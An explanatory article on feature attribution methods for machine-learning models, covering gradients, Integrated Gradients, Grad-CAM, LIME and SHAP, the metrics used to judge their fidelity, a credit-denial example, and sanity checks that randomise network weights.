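# Feature attribution and dialogue as explanations of AI models: fidelity, feature interactions and usefulness to people

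## What does a feature attribution say about a model?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. A trained model can be treated as a function f fitted to past examples. Its inputs are features, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a loan application. Its output is a number, such as a probability, a price or a risk score. A feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each feature a number for its contribution to that prediction. A saliency map shows these numbers as a heat map over the pixels of an image or the words of a text.

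The best-known feature attribution methods date from 2016 and 2017. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, July 2026), a survey, still counts attribution among the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users. Researchers have long argued over whether attributions describe the model accurately, what they leave out when features interact, and whether they help people do better. Some have proposed replacing the fixed chart with a conversation about the model or a debate between two programs.

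Lundberg and Lee (2017) say in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, since anyone can read it. Nobody can read a deep network or a thousand decision trees that way, so the explanation has to be simpler than the model.

People want predictions explained for different reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts flu. If she sees that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it, she can check this against what she knows of the patient. A developer may want to catch a model that is right for bad reasons. Ribeiro's group trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. The explanations showed that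 it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On separate web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%.

Explanations can also be useful to the person affected by a model's decision. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, give the example of a loan applicant with no checking account and a poor credit history, who would find it useful to know how much of an improvement in their score each change would account for. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, say the purpose of an explanation depends on how good the model is compared with people. When the model is much weaker, explanations help researchers find its failures. When it is about as good, they help users decide how far to trust it, and when it is better, as in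 chess or Go, they might teach people to play better.

### Gradients, paths and heat maps

The function f = 3a + 2b outputs 5 when a = 1 and b = 1, and most people would credit 3 of that to a and 2 to b. A deep network has no such coefficients, but it does have a gradient, which gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient of the linear function is (3, 2), which matches its coefficients. The earliest saliency maps for deep networks plotted the gradient, or its size, for each pixel.

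The analogy with coefficients fails where the function flattens out. Take f = min(1, a), which rises with a until a reaches 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At a = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would leave the feature blank, although the output would drop from 1 to 0 if a were 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this function, written in another form, as their case against plain gradients. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline, which is the value that a method puts in place of a feature when it treats that feature as absent. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, collects the gradient at every point on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

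IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′), dα

As a goes from 0 to 2, the slope of min(1, a) is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1.

Both numbers are correct. The 0 is the effect of slightly increasing or decreasing a, and the 1 is the difference between having a = 2 and having a = 0. An applicant needs the first number to learn whether a little more income would raise her score, and the second to learn why her score is as high as it is. A heat map can be misread if it isn't labeled with which of the two it shows.

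Integrated Gradients attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. Sundararajan and his co-authors call this completeness. In practice, the software approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen or a few hundred steps. Completeness provides a check on this approximation, because a wrong total means the steps were too coarse.

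Grad-CAM works on image networks and produces a map that is specific to one class but lacks pixel detail. A convolutional network passes an image through many layers, and the last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern at each position. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the score for one class, say "tiger cat", with respect to every cell in these grids, then averages the gradients within each grid to get that grid's weight. It takes the weighted sum of the grids, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In the networks that Selvaraju's team used for illustration, the grids were 14 by 14 cells, so the map can show where the cat is but not whether its stripes mattered.

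The same team had a good reason to accept Grad-CAM's blur, because its maps distinguished between classes. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted only the cat for the class "cat" and only the dog for the class "dog". An older technique called guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient as it passes back through the network, drew crisp outlines, but they were nearly identical for the two classes.

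### LIME and SHAP

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs only a model's outputs, whereas gradients require access to its internals. LIME describes the input in terms a person can follow, such as which words are present in a text or which patches are present in an image. It makes many altered copies with some words deleted or some patches greyed out, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The explanation is the linear model's coefficients for a limited number of words or patches. This linear model is called a surrogate model, and it is meant to be accurate only for inputs close to the original. The way the input is described can also make the right explanation impossible to express. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of patches will reveal this, because the tone is in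 all of them.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, borrows from the theory of cooperative games, which studies how to divide a joint payoff among players. The players here are the features. The coalition value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present and the baseline, or an average over other inputs, stands in for the rest. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which the features can be added. With d features,

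φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For f = 3a + 2b at (1, 1) with baseline 0, the four coalition values are v(∅) = 0, v({a}) = 3, v({b}) = 2 and v({a, b}) = 5. Feature a adds 3 − 0 = 3 if it joins first and 5 − 2 = 3 if it joins second. Each case has weight ½, so the Shapley value of a is 3. The same steps give 2 for b. The gradient and Integrated Gradients from 0 also give 3 and 2, so linear examples make the choice of method look unimportant.

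The choice between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values looks important once the function is not a sum of single-feature terms. Sundararajan and his co-authors compare the two methods on f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller feature, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1 and gives x₂ nothing. The Shapley values are ½ and ½ because neither feature raises the output alone. They thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result, and it is hard to see what experiment on the model could settle the choice.

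Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem, which shows that only these values meet three conditions. The attributions and a constant must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every coalition as before. The theorem takes v as given, so it doesn't help us choose v.

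Exact calculation takes a lot of computation, because d features form 2^d coalitions, or about a million for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values with LIME's regression. They proved that this regression returns the exact Shapley values if it covers all the coalitions, uses a particular weighting and has no penalty on the length of the list. That weighting favours nearly empty and nearly full coalitions equally, whereas LIME gives most weight to copies close to the original. For models built from decision trees, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found an exact algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially. They estimated that sampling would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney-disease data with comparable precision. They also conceded that a single number per feature merges the feature's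 effect alone with its effect in combination with others.

The methods make different demands on the model and on the computer:

| Method | Access to the model | Work for one explanation | Sum equals f(input) − f(baseline)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivatives | One backward pass | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Derivatives at an inner layer | One forward and one partial backward pass | No |
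| LIME | Outputs only | Often thousands of model runs | Not in general |
| SHAP | Outputs only, or the tree structure | 2^d coalitions, a sample of them, or the tree algorithm | Yes |

### The choice of baseline

An attribution that uses a baseline explains the output relative to that baseline, so a different baseline can give different numbers for the same model. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose f = 3a + 2b, where a averages 0.5 and b averages 1. At (1, 1), the SHAP values are 1.5 for a and 0 for b, because b is at its average. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are 3 and 2. Sarpong and Commey give an example with a product, f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). From baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes ½ to each feature. From baseline (1, 0), it attributes 0 to x₁ and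 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs from the baseline.

There is no agreed baseline for images. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is near zero. They thought random noise would also work, but that black might show edges more cleanly. With a black baseline, however, a fully black pixel always gets zero attribution, because the formula multiplies by the pixel's distance from the baseline. A black cat's coat can therefore get no credit, however much the prediction depends on it. Sarpong and Commey judge a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and recommend a blurred copy or an average image. They cite earlier work in which switching from a zero to a mean baseline could reverse the sign of the attribution for most features.

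SHAP values depend on a related choice when features are correlated. Suppose a model's output is a, and b is always a copy of a in the data. Both are 1 in the input being explained and 0 on average. If absent features take their average values whatever the other features are, then v({b}) = 0, and a gets the full credit of 1. If v({b}) is instead the average output among inputs that have b = 1, then a is also 1 in all of them, so v({b}) = 1 and the two features get ½ each, although the model does not use b. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages like these, but to make the calculation practical they suggest assuming that the features are independent, which leads back to unconditional averages. Sarpong and Commey report that specialists still disagree about which to use. Some object that conditional averages confuse association with cause, while others object that unconditional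 averages require running the model on combinations of values that never occur.

Sarpong and Commey's survey reduces feature attribution to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with, which path to follow, which altered inputs to try, and which quantity to pass back through the network's layers. Every method makes at least one of these choices, and they conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, such disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods share the same choices. That seems right, and it means that whoever publishes a heat map needs to disclose the choices behind it, so they offer a ten-item checklist of what to report.

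The survey's literature search ended in April 2025, and it mostly covers classifiers and other models with a single numerical output. Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models largely an open problem. The same prompt can produce different texts, computing gradients takes a lot of processing in models that large, and it is unclear whether a feature should be a fragment of a word, a phrase or a whole document.

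### Fidelity, plausibility and usefulness

An explanation can be good in at least three senses. Fidelity, which much of the literature calls faithfulness, is how accurately the explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is true of the model. Usefulness is how much the explanation helps a person do things such as predict the model's behavior, find its errors or make good decisions using the model.

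An explanation can describe a model accurately even when the reason it gives is implausible, as an experiment by Ribeiro and his co-authors shows. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with LIME explanations that highlighted the snow. The explanations were accurate about the classifier, and they helped the students assess it. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the pictures may account for part of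 the change.

Guided backpropagation produces sharp outlines that look like what a person would point to, but Sarpong and Commey report that these outlines stay much the same when researchers replace the network's learned weights with random ones.

Fidelity does not guarantee usefulness either. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a list of several thousand weights may describe a model exactly and still be too long for anyone to understand. When they asked members of the public to choose between two text classifiers, they limited each explanation to six words.

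## How is fidelity measured when the true explanation is unknown?

When the true explanation of a model's output is unknown, researchers can't check an attribution against it directly, so they experiment on the model. Changing a pixel or word with a high attribution should change the output more than changing the others does. Most fidelity scores measure some version of this, but they differ in which features the experimenter changes, what replaces them, and what counts as a good result.

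### Scores that remove features

The usual tests for saliency maps are deletion and insertion curves. To draw a deletion curve, the experimenter ranks the pixels by attribution, removes the top few percent, and records the probability that the model still gives to the class it originally predicted. The experimenter then removes the next few percent, and so on until nothing is left. If the map is accurate, the probability falls early, so a small area under the curve is a good score. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, and here a large area is good. Let N be the full set of features and Sₖ the k features with the highest attributions. In terms of coalition values,

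deletion = average of v(N ∖ Sₖ) over all k

insertion = average of v(Sₖ) over all k

For f = 3a + 2b at (1, 1) with baseline 0, ranking a first gives the deletion curve 5, 2, 0, which averages 2.33. Ranking b first gives 5, 3, 0, which averages 2.67. A lower average is better, so the metric correctly favors ranking a first. Both curves depend only on the order of the features, so attributing 300 to a and 2 to b would score the same as attributing 3 and 2.

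For text classifiers, an explanation is often a short list of words rather than a full ranking. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for such lists in 2020, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give their formulas. For a list R,

sufficiency = v(N) − v(R)

comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N ∖ R)

Sufficiency is the loss when the model gets only the listed words, and comprehensiveness is the loss when it gets everything except those words. A good explanation has a low sufficiency value and a high comprehensiveness value.

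The two scores can rank explanations of the same prediction differently. Suppose a model with four features gives its predicted class a score of 0.90. Explanation A lists features 1 and 2, and explanation B lists features 1 and 3.

| Explanation | Score with only these features | Score without them | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = {1, 2} | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
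| B = {1, 3} | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A is better on sufficiency, but B is better on comprehensiveness. Features 1 and 2 nearly reproduce the prediction alone, but features 3 and 4 can partly replace them, so removing 1 and 2 still leaves a score of 0.60. Removing features 1 and 3 lowers the score further. A is therefore the better list for finding which features are enough for the prediction, and B for finding which features it can least do without. DeYoung's group also averaged both scores over several list lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. This avoids having to pick one length, but it wouldn't settle whether A or B is better, because they have the same length.

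Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also takes the size of the attributions into account. The experimenter subtracts a change I from the input x and compares the drop in output that the attribution φ predicts with the drop that occurs:

infidelity = average of ( φ · I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² over many changes I

The product φ · I sums each feature's attribution times its change, so φ has to be an effect per unit of change. A perfect attribution has an infidelity of zero.

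Which method scores better depends heavily on the changes the experimenter tries. Take f = min(1, a) at a = 2 again, where the gradient is 0 and Integrated Gradients estimates an effect of ½ per unit of a. If the experimenter makes a small change, lowering a by 0.5, the output stays at 1, so the gradient is exactly right and Integrated Gradients has a squared error of 0.0625. If the experimenter makes a larger change, lowering a by 2, the output falls from 1 to 0, so Integrated Gradients is exactly right and the gradient has a squared error of 1.

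### Inputs unlike the training data

All of these scores are open to the objection that they test the model on unfamiliar inputs. A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. If the probability of "cat" collapses, the score doesn't show whether the black pixels hid the evidence for a cat or the network simply behaved erratically because the picture was so strange. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that when a method replaces words with zeros, random words or arbitrary masks, the measured effect shows how the model extrapolates rather than what the original words did.

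There is little reason to expect the disturbance to be equal for every explanation, though it might not matter if it were. Removing the pixels that a speckled map ranks highest leaves holes all over the image, while doing the same with a smooth map leaves one compact hole. A network could react differently to the two patterns even if the removed pixels were equally important.

One way to make a model familiar with the gaps left by removed pixels is to retrain it on images that contain them. Hooker and colleagues did this in 2019 with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They removed the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest, trained a new model on the altered images, and measured how much accuracy fell. If accuracy hardly falls, the removed pixels held little that the model needed. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, recall that several attribution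 methods did about as badly on this test as random rankings.

Retraining has a serious drawback, however, because the new model is not the one that the attribution explained. Suppose again that the model uses only a, and that b is always a copy of a in the data. When the experimenter removes a under ROAR, the new model learns to use b and accuracy doesn't fall, so an attribution that correctly gives all the credit to a gets a bad score. ROAR measures whether the removed features carried information that the remaining ones lack, which depends on the data as much as on the model. It also requires retraining for every attribution method and every share of pixels removed.

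Another reply is to keep the original model and fill the gaps better. Poolpol and colleagues report that later work found fixed fill values could distort the results, which led to methods such as ROAD ("remove and debias"). ROAD estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours, so the filled image looks more like a photograph. But a good fill can restore what the experimenter meant to remove. For example, if a removed patch of blue sky is filled with the colour of the sky around it, the image still shows sky there. A small drop may then mean either that the patch was unimportant or that the surrounding pixels supplied the same information.

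Madsen's group, at the company Guide Labs, address this problem by changing how the model is trained. While training their language model, Steerling-8B, the software replaces a random share of the words, from none to all of them, with a marker that means "hidden", and the model learns to restore the originals. The marker is therefore a familiar input that stands for missing information. To measure a word's effect, one can replace it with the marker and see how much the output's score changes. Madsen and colleagues call an intervention valid if the model was trained on that kind of intervention, and hiding a word meets that condition. They credit work from 2024 with doing the same when fine-tuning an existing model, and extend it to training from scratch.

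This is the most direct answer to the objection, but only people who control a model's training can use it, and it covers less than it first appears to. Madsen and colleagues compute attributions with Integrated Gradients, using the marker as the baseline. The path runs from the list of numbers that represents the marker inside the model to the list that represents the actual word. Only the two ends of this path are states on which the model was trained, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as running through such states. The points between are blends of a marker and a word, and the training text contained only whole markers and whole words.

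Validity also doesn't make an attribution correct. Madsen and colleagues separately require agreement, which means that the change an attribution predicts must match the observed change within a stated tolerance. This is close to what infidelity measures, and training on hidden words does not guarantee agreement.

### How much the infill changes the results

Poolpol and colleagues tested whether the choice of infill affects every explanation equally, in which case researchers could use any infill and still trust the ranking of methods. From a public collection of 1,022 breast MRI scans, each of one breast, they used 792 to train a vision transformer to distinguish between no lesion, a benign lesion and a malignant one. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and mixes information between them through attention weights. The model classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. This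 accuracy is modest, but an explanation of a mediocre model can still be accurate.

The researchers ranked the patches with each saliency method, removed them in steps of 5%, and recorded the model's confidence. They removed patches in four ways. Black and white infill used values well outside the range of the test scans. Another infill used the darkest value in the scan itself. Attention masking blocks a patch's attention weights, so the network computes its answer without that patch and nothing has to take its place. The areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better, include these:

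| Infill | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers with gradients for one class, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that skips the averaging of gradients. With black infill, every method was about as good as removing patches at random, and HiResCAM was slightly worse, probably because a few black patches anywhere in the scan ruined the prediction. All the results with black infill lie between 0.346 and 0.358, close to the 0.333 that a three-class model would average over the classes if it gave the same three probabilities for every scan. With attention masking, random removal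 did much less damage, and the results of the saliency methods were clearly different from those of random removal.

In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the infill mainly changed how well the test distinguished good maps from random ones. A researcher who had used only black infill could have concluded that none of the maps was accurate. The paper also concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement strategy, but its results support a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places from one infill to another, but their 95% confidence intervals always overlap, and the two lead the class-specific methods under all four infills.

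How much of the curve was scored made a similarly small difference. With attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the full deletion curve. Over the first 30% of removals, Gradient Attention Rollout did better, scoring 0.110 against Grad-CAM's 0.117 (lower is better), while Grad-CAM led on insertion, with 0.637 against 0.621. The intervals overlap in both cases. Poolpol and colleagues also say that the size of the pieces removed affects scores, although their experiment did not vary it.

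The clearest reversal in the study was between Grad-CAM and last-layer attention, which plots the attention weights of the final layer. Last-layer attention produces one map per scan whatever the class, so the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes to compare the two fairly. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion area, where lower is better, from 0.336 to 0.475. Last-layer attention scored 0.407, so it beat the averaged Grad-CAM map but not the single-class one. None of the intervals for these scores overlap.

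Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, propose scores for questions that the usual curves don't cover. Someone may want to know why a model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", or why it chose a dog of any kind. Fur texture could explain the choice of breed but not the choice of dog over cat. A deletion curve follows the score of a single class, so it cannot test an explanation of the choice between two. For one of their scores, they remove the regions that supposedly favour one class over another and track the gap between the two probabilities. Across ten methods and four network architectures, they filled the removed regions with black by default and found the same trends with blurring, noise and other infills. Black infill evidently does less harm in some settings than it did on the MRI scans.

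### Training an explainer on the score

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, reason that if a good insertion curve makes a good explanation, one should optimise the curve directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, attaches a second network to the classifier and trains it to rank the pixels. At each training step, the method picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, and replaces the rest with zeros, a blurred copy or random noise. It then adjusts the second network, but not the classifier, to raise the classifier's probability for its original class. Averaged over all k, that probability is the area under the insertion curve. Because a strict ranking has no useful gradient, the method adds random noise to the attributions and uses a smooth approximation of the cut-off at k.

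Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 photographs and compared it with eight other methods on 1,000 more, using four image classifiers. They scored each method by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, RISE 0.422, Integrated Gradients 0.374 and the plain gradient 0.294. RISE works by averaging a model's responses over many randomly masked copies of an image. Ra-NEM came first on three of the four classifiers. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE.

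They also checked whether the infill changed the order, using a convolutional network called ConvNeXt. Higher is better here:

| Infill | RISE | Integrated Gradients | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.266 | 0.138 | 0.429 |
| Zero | 0.267 | 0.191 | 0.466 |
| Blur | 0.198 | 0.160 | 0.261 |

The order stayed the same, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrank from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blurring. Ra-NEM was trained on the same infills (zeros, blurring and noise), so this comparison does not test it on an unfamiliar one. The team also measured how much of an image they had to remove before the predicted class changed. On ConvNeXt, they had to remove 21% using Ra-NEM's ranking, 44% using RISE's and 53% using that of Integrated Gradients. This check is more independent because Ra-NEM was not trained on it directly, but it again used zeros as the infill.

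The training objective also favours sufficiency, because it rewards the second network for finding pixels that are enough to keep the prediction. Møller and colleagues derive the same objective from a deletion curve, but their curve removes the least important features first. With the same infill, its area is one minus the insertion area, so it adds no information. The usual deletion curve, which removes the most important features first, does add information. In the four-feature example, keeping features 1 and 2 preserves the prediction best, but removing features 1 and 3 damages it more than removing features 1 and 2.

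A single ranking can be the best at every k only if the best set of k + 1 features always contains the best set of k. Møller and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic for many models, and it can easily fail when features act jointly. They still consider their method reasonable because it looks for a ranking that works well across all values of k.

### Why the scores disagree

Shanklin and colleagues offer a general account of these disagreements. They break a fidelity score into a set of comparisons, an assessment and an aggregation. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the experimenter tries. The assessment is the rule for what counts as a favourable response to each one. The aggregation combines the assessments into a single number, usually by averaging. As a formula,

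fidelity(e) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

where e is the explanation, ν is the distribution of comparisons ω, ℓ is the assessment and 𝒜 is the aggregation. They rewrite eight published scores in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. ROAR does not fit, because it changes the model as well as the input.

The eight scores test three kinds of claim:

| Score | Claim it tests | Altered inputs | Good result |
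|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The numbers predict changes in output | Changes from a chosen distribution | Observed change equals predicted change |
| Faithfulness correlation | The numbers predict changes in output | Random sets of features at their baseline | Bigger drops for sets with bigger total attributions |
| Comprehensiveness | The prediction depends on these features | Listed features removed | Large drop |
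| Area over the perturbation curve | The prediction depends on these features | Top-ranked features scrambled step by step | Large average drop |
| Prediction gap on important features | The prediction depends on these features | Noise on top-ranked features | Large change, up or down |
| Sufficiency | These features are enough | Only listed features kept | High remaining score |
| Insertion | These features are enough | Top-ranked features restored to a blurred image | High average score |
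| Prediction gap on unimportant features | The other features don't matter | Noise on the remaining features | Little change, up or down |

The last three rows are under one heading in the paper, retained support and invariance. Measures of similar properties can still differ in detail. If removing a feature raises the score of the predicted class, the explanation does worse on comprehensiveness, because the drop is negative, but better on the prediction gap, which ignores the direction of change.

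To prove that common scores can rank explanations in opposite orders, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four on-or-off features, all of them on. Its full score is 20. Switching off features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The pairs behave differently: features 1 and 2 alone score 1, features 2 and 3 score 7, features 3 and 4 score 6, and features 1 and 4 score 5. The proof compares three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

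| Attribution to features 1–4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution ranks first on one fidelity measure. The attribution 12, 3, 2, 1 perfectly predicts the effect of switching off any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But with only its top two features on, the model scores just 1 out of 20, because most of feature 1's effect depends on other features being on. Any two measures rank at least one pair of these attributions in opposite orders. The model isn't especially odd, since switching a feature on never lowers its score.

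Shanklin and colleagues conclude that fidelity is an incomplete requirement. An explanation should describe the model accurately, but a list of words or numbers leaves its claim about the model unclear. It might mean that the prediction depends on these words or that these words are enough to produce it. On this reading, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are legitimate measures of different claims, and the user has to decide which claim matters.

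Others have taken such disagreements as evidence that the scores measure fidelity poorly. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to saliency metrics. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the tests showed that the metrics did not measure the same notion of fidelity. Shanklin's team also cite a 2025 study in which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues judged some scores "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Sarpong and Commey write that evaluations on the same benchmarks have led to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

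The four-feature proof is strong evidence that unreliable measurement can't fully explain why the scores disagree, because they disagree there without any sampling, noise or approximation. So a low correlation between sufficiency and comprehensiveness doesn't by itself show that either is faulty. However, the proof uses a function built for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur in real models.

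A score can test a legitimate claim and still be unreliable. If it ranks two methods in one order on one batch of images and in the reverse order on the next, a difference in claims can't explain the reversal, because the claim hasn't changed. The swaps between Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout in the MRI study may be noise of this kind. The choice of infill is harder to classify. Shanklin and colleagues allow that this choice of reference may be part of the claim in some settings and a source of measurement error in others. A loan applicant who wants to know why she fell short of an approved borrower has a reason to use that borrower as the reference, but there is no similar reason to compare a scan with a copy that has black squares on it.

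### Reasons for a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues test their account on credit denials in the United States. A creditor that turns down an applicant must send a notice giving the "principal reasons" for the denial. The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. The US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation still apply.

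Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons, and the bank later filed for a patent on it. Their method groups related features into factors, such as several measures of credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors. The factors with the largest values go into the notice. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this method picks the same reasons as a particular version of faithfulness correlation. The method therefore implies a definition of fidelity, which can be checked against the law and the purpose of the notice.

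They find good support for using someone who barely qualified as the reference. The notice explains why the creditor denied the application instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant see where she fell short. One of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's method allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, with favourable values at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

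The treatment of joint effects is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, measured in log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Past missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, with 2 for credit history and 2 for credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

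Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give conflicting results for this notice too. Missed payments and inquiries alone account for 5.5 of the total of 9.5, while missed payments and credit use alone account for only 3, so the bank's notice scores higher on sufficiency. Correcting missed payments and inquiries removes 5.5, while correcting missed payments and credit use removes 7, so a notice that listed credit use instead of inquiries would score higher on comprehensiveness.

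Shanklin and colleagues reject a general rule that the notice should list whichever factors would lower the risk most if the applicant corrected them one at a time. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one of them changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. They conclude that a creditor who uses Shapley values would still have to show why dividing joint effects equally should decide which reasons the applicant sees.

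## Do attribution methods pass tests where the right answer is known?

Researchers can avoid some of the arguments over removal scores by using tests whose answers they already know. They can scramble a network's weights and check whether its saliency map changes. They can plant a cue in the training data, so that a correct map has to highlight it. Or they can alter a feature inside a model and compare the effect with the attribution.

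### Scrambling the weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a saliency map that stays the same when random numbers replace those weights can't be describing what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by randomising the layers one after another, from the output down, and comparing each new map with the original. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but can only guess on new ones.

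The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps, which show crisp outlines, did not change however many layers the team randomised, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply those outlines by a Grad-CAM map. When a network had learned shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. The maps that changed least also looked most like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model.

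Integrated Gradients passed or failed the randomisation test depending on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. The method multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline the image remains visible in the attribution map. For four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, one set of random gradients might give attributions of 0, 0, 0.6 and −0.9, and another might give 0, 0, −0.4 and 0.5. Both maps rank the pixels identically if the signs are ignored, but their rank correlation is −1 if the signs are kept. Over many random draws, the signed correlation would average zero. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difference in real networks, where the outline of a bird remained visible through several rounds of randomisation although the signed correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

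Even whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues count it as a pass, but its maps were among those that changed least, along with guided backpropagation's, when measured by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

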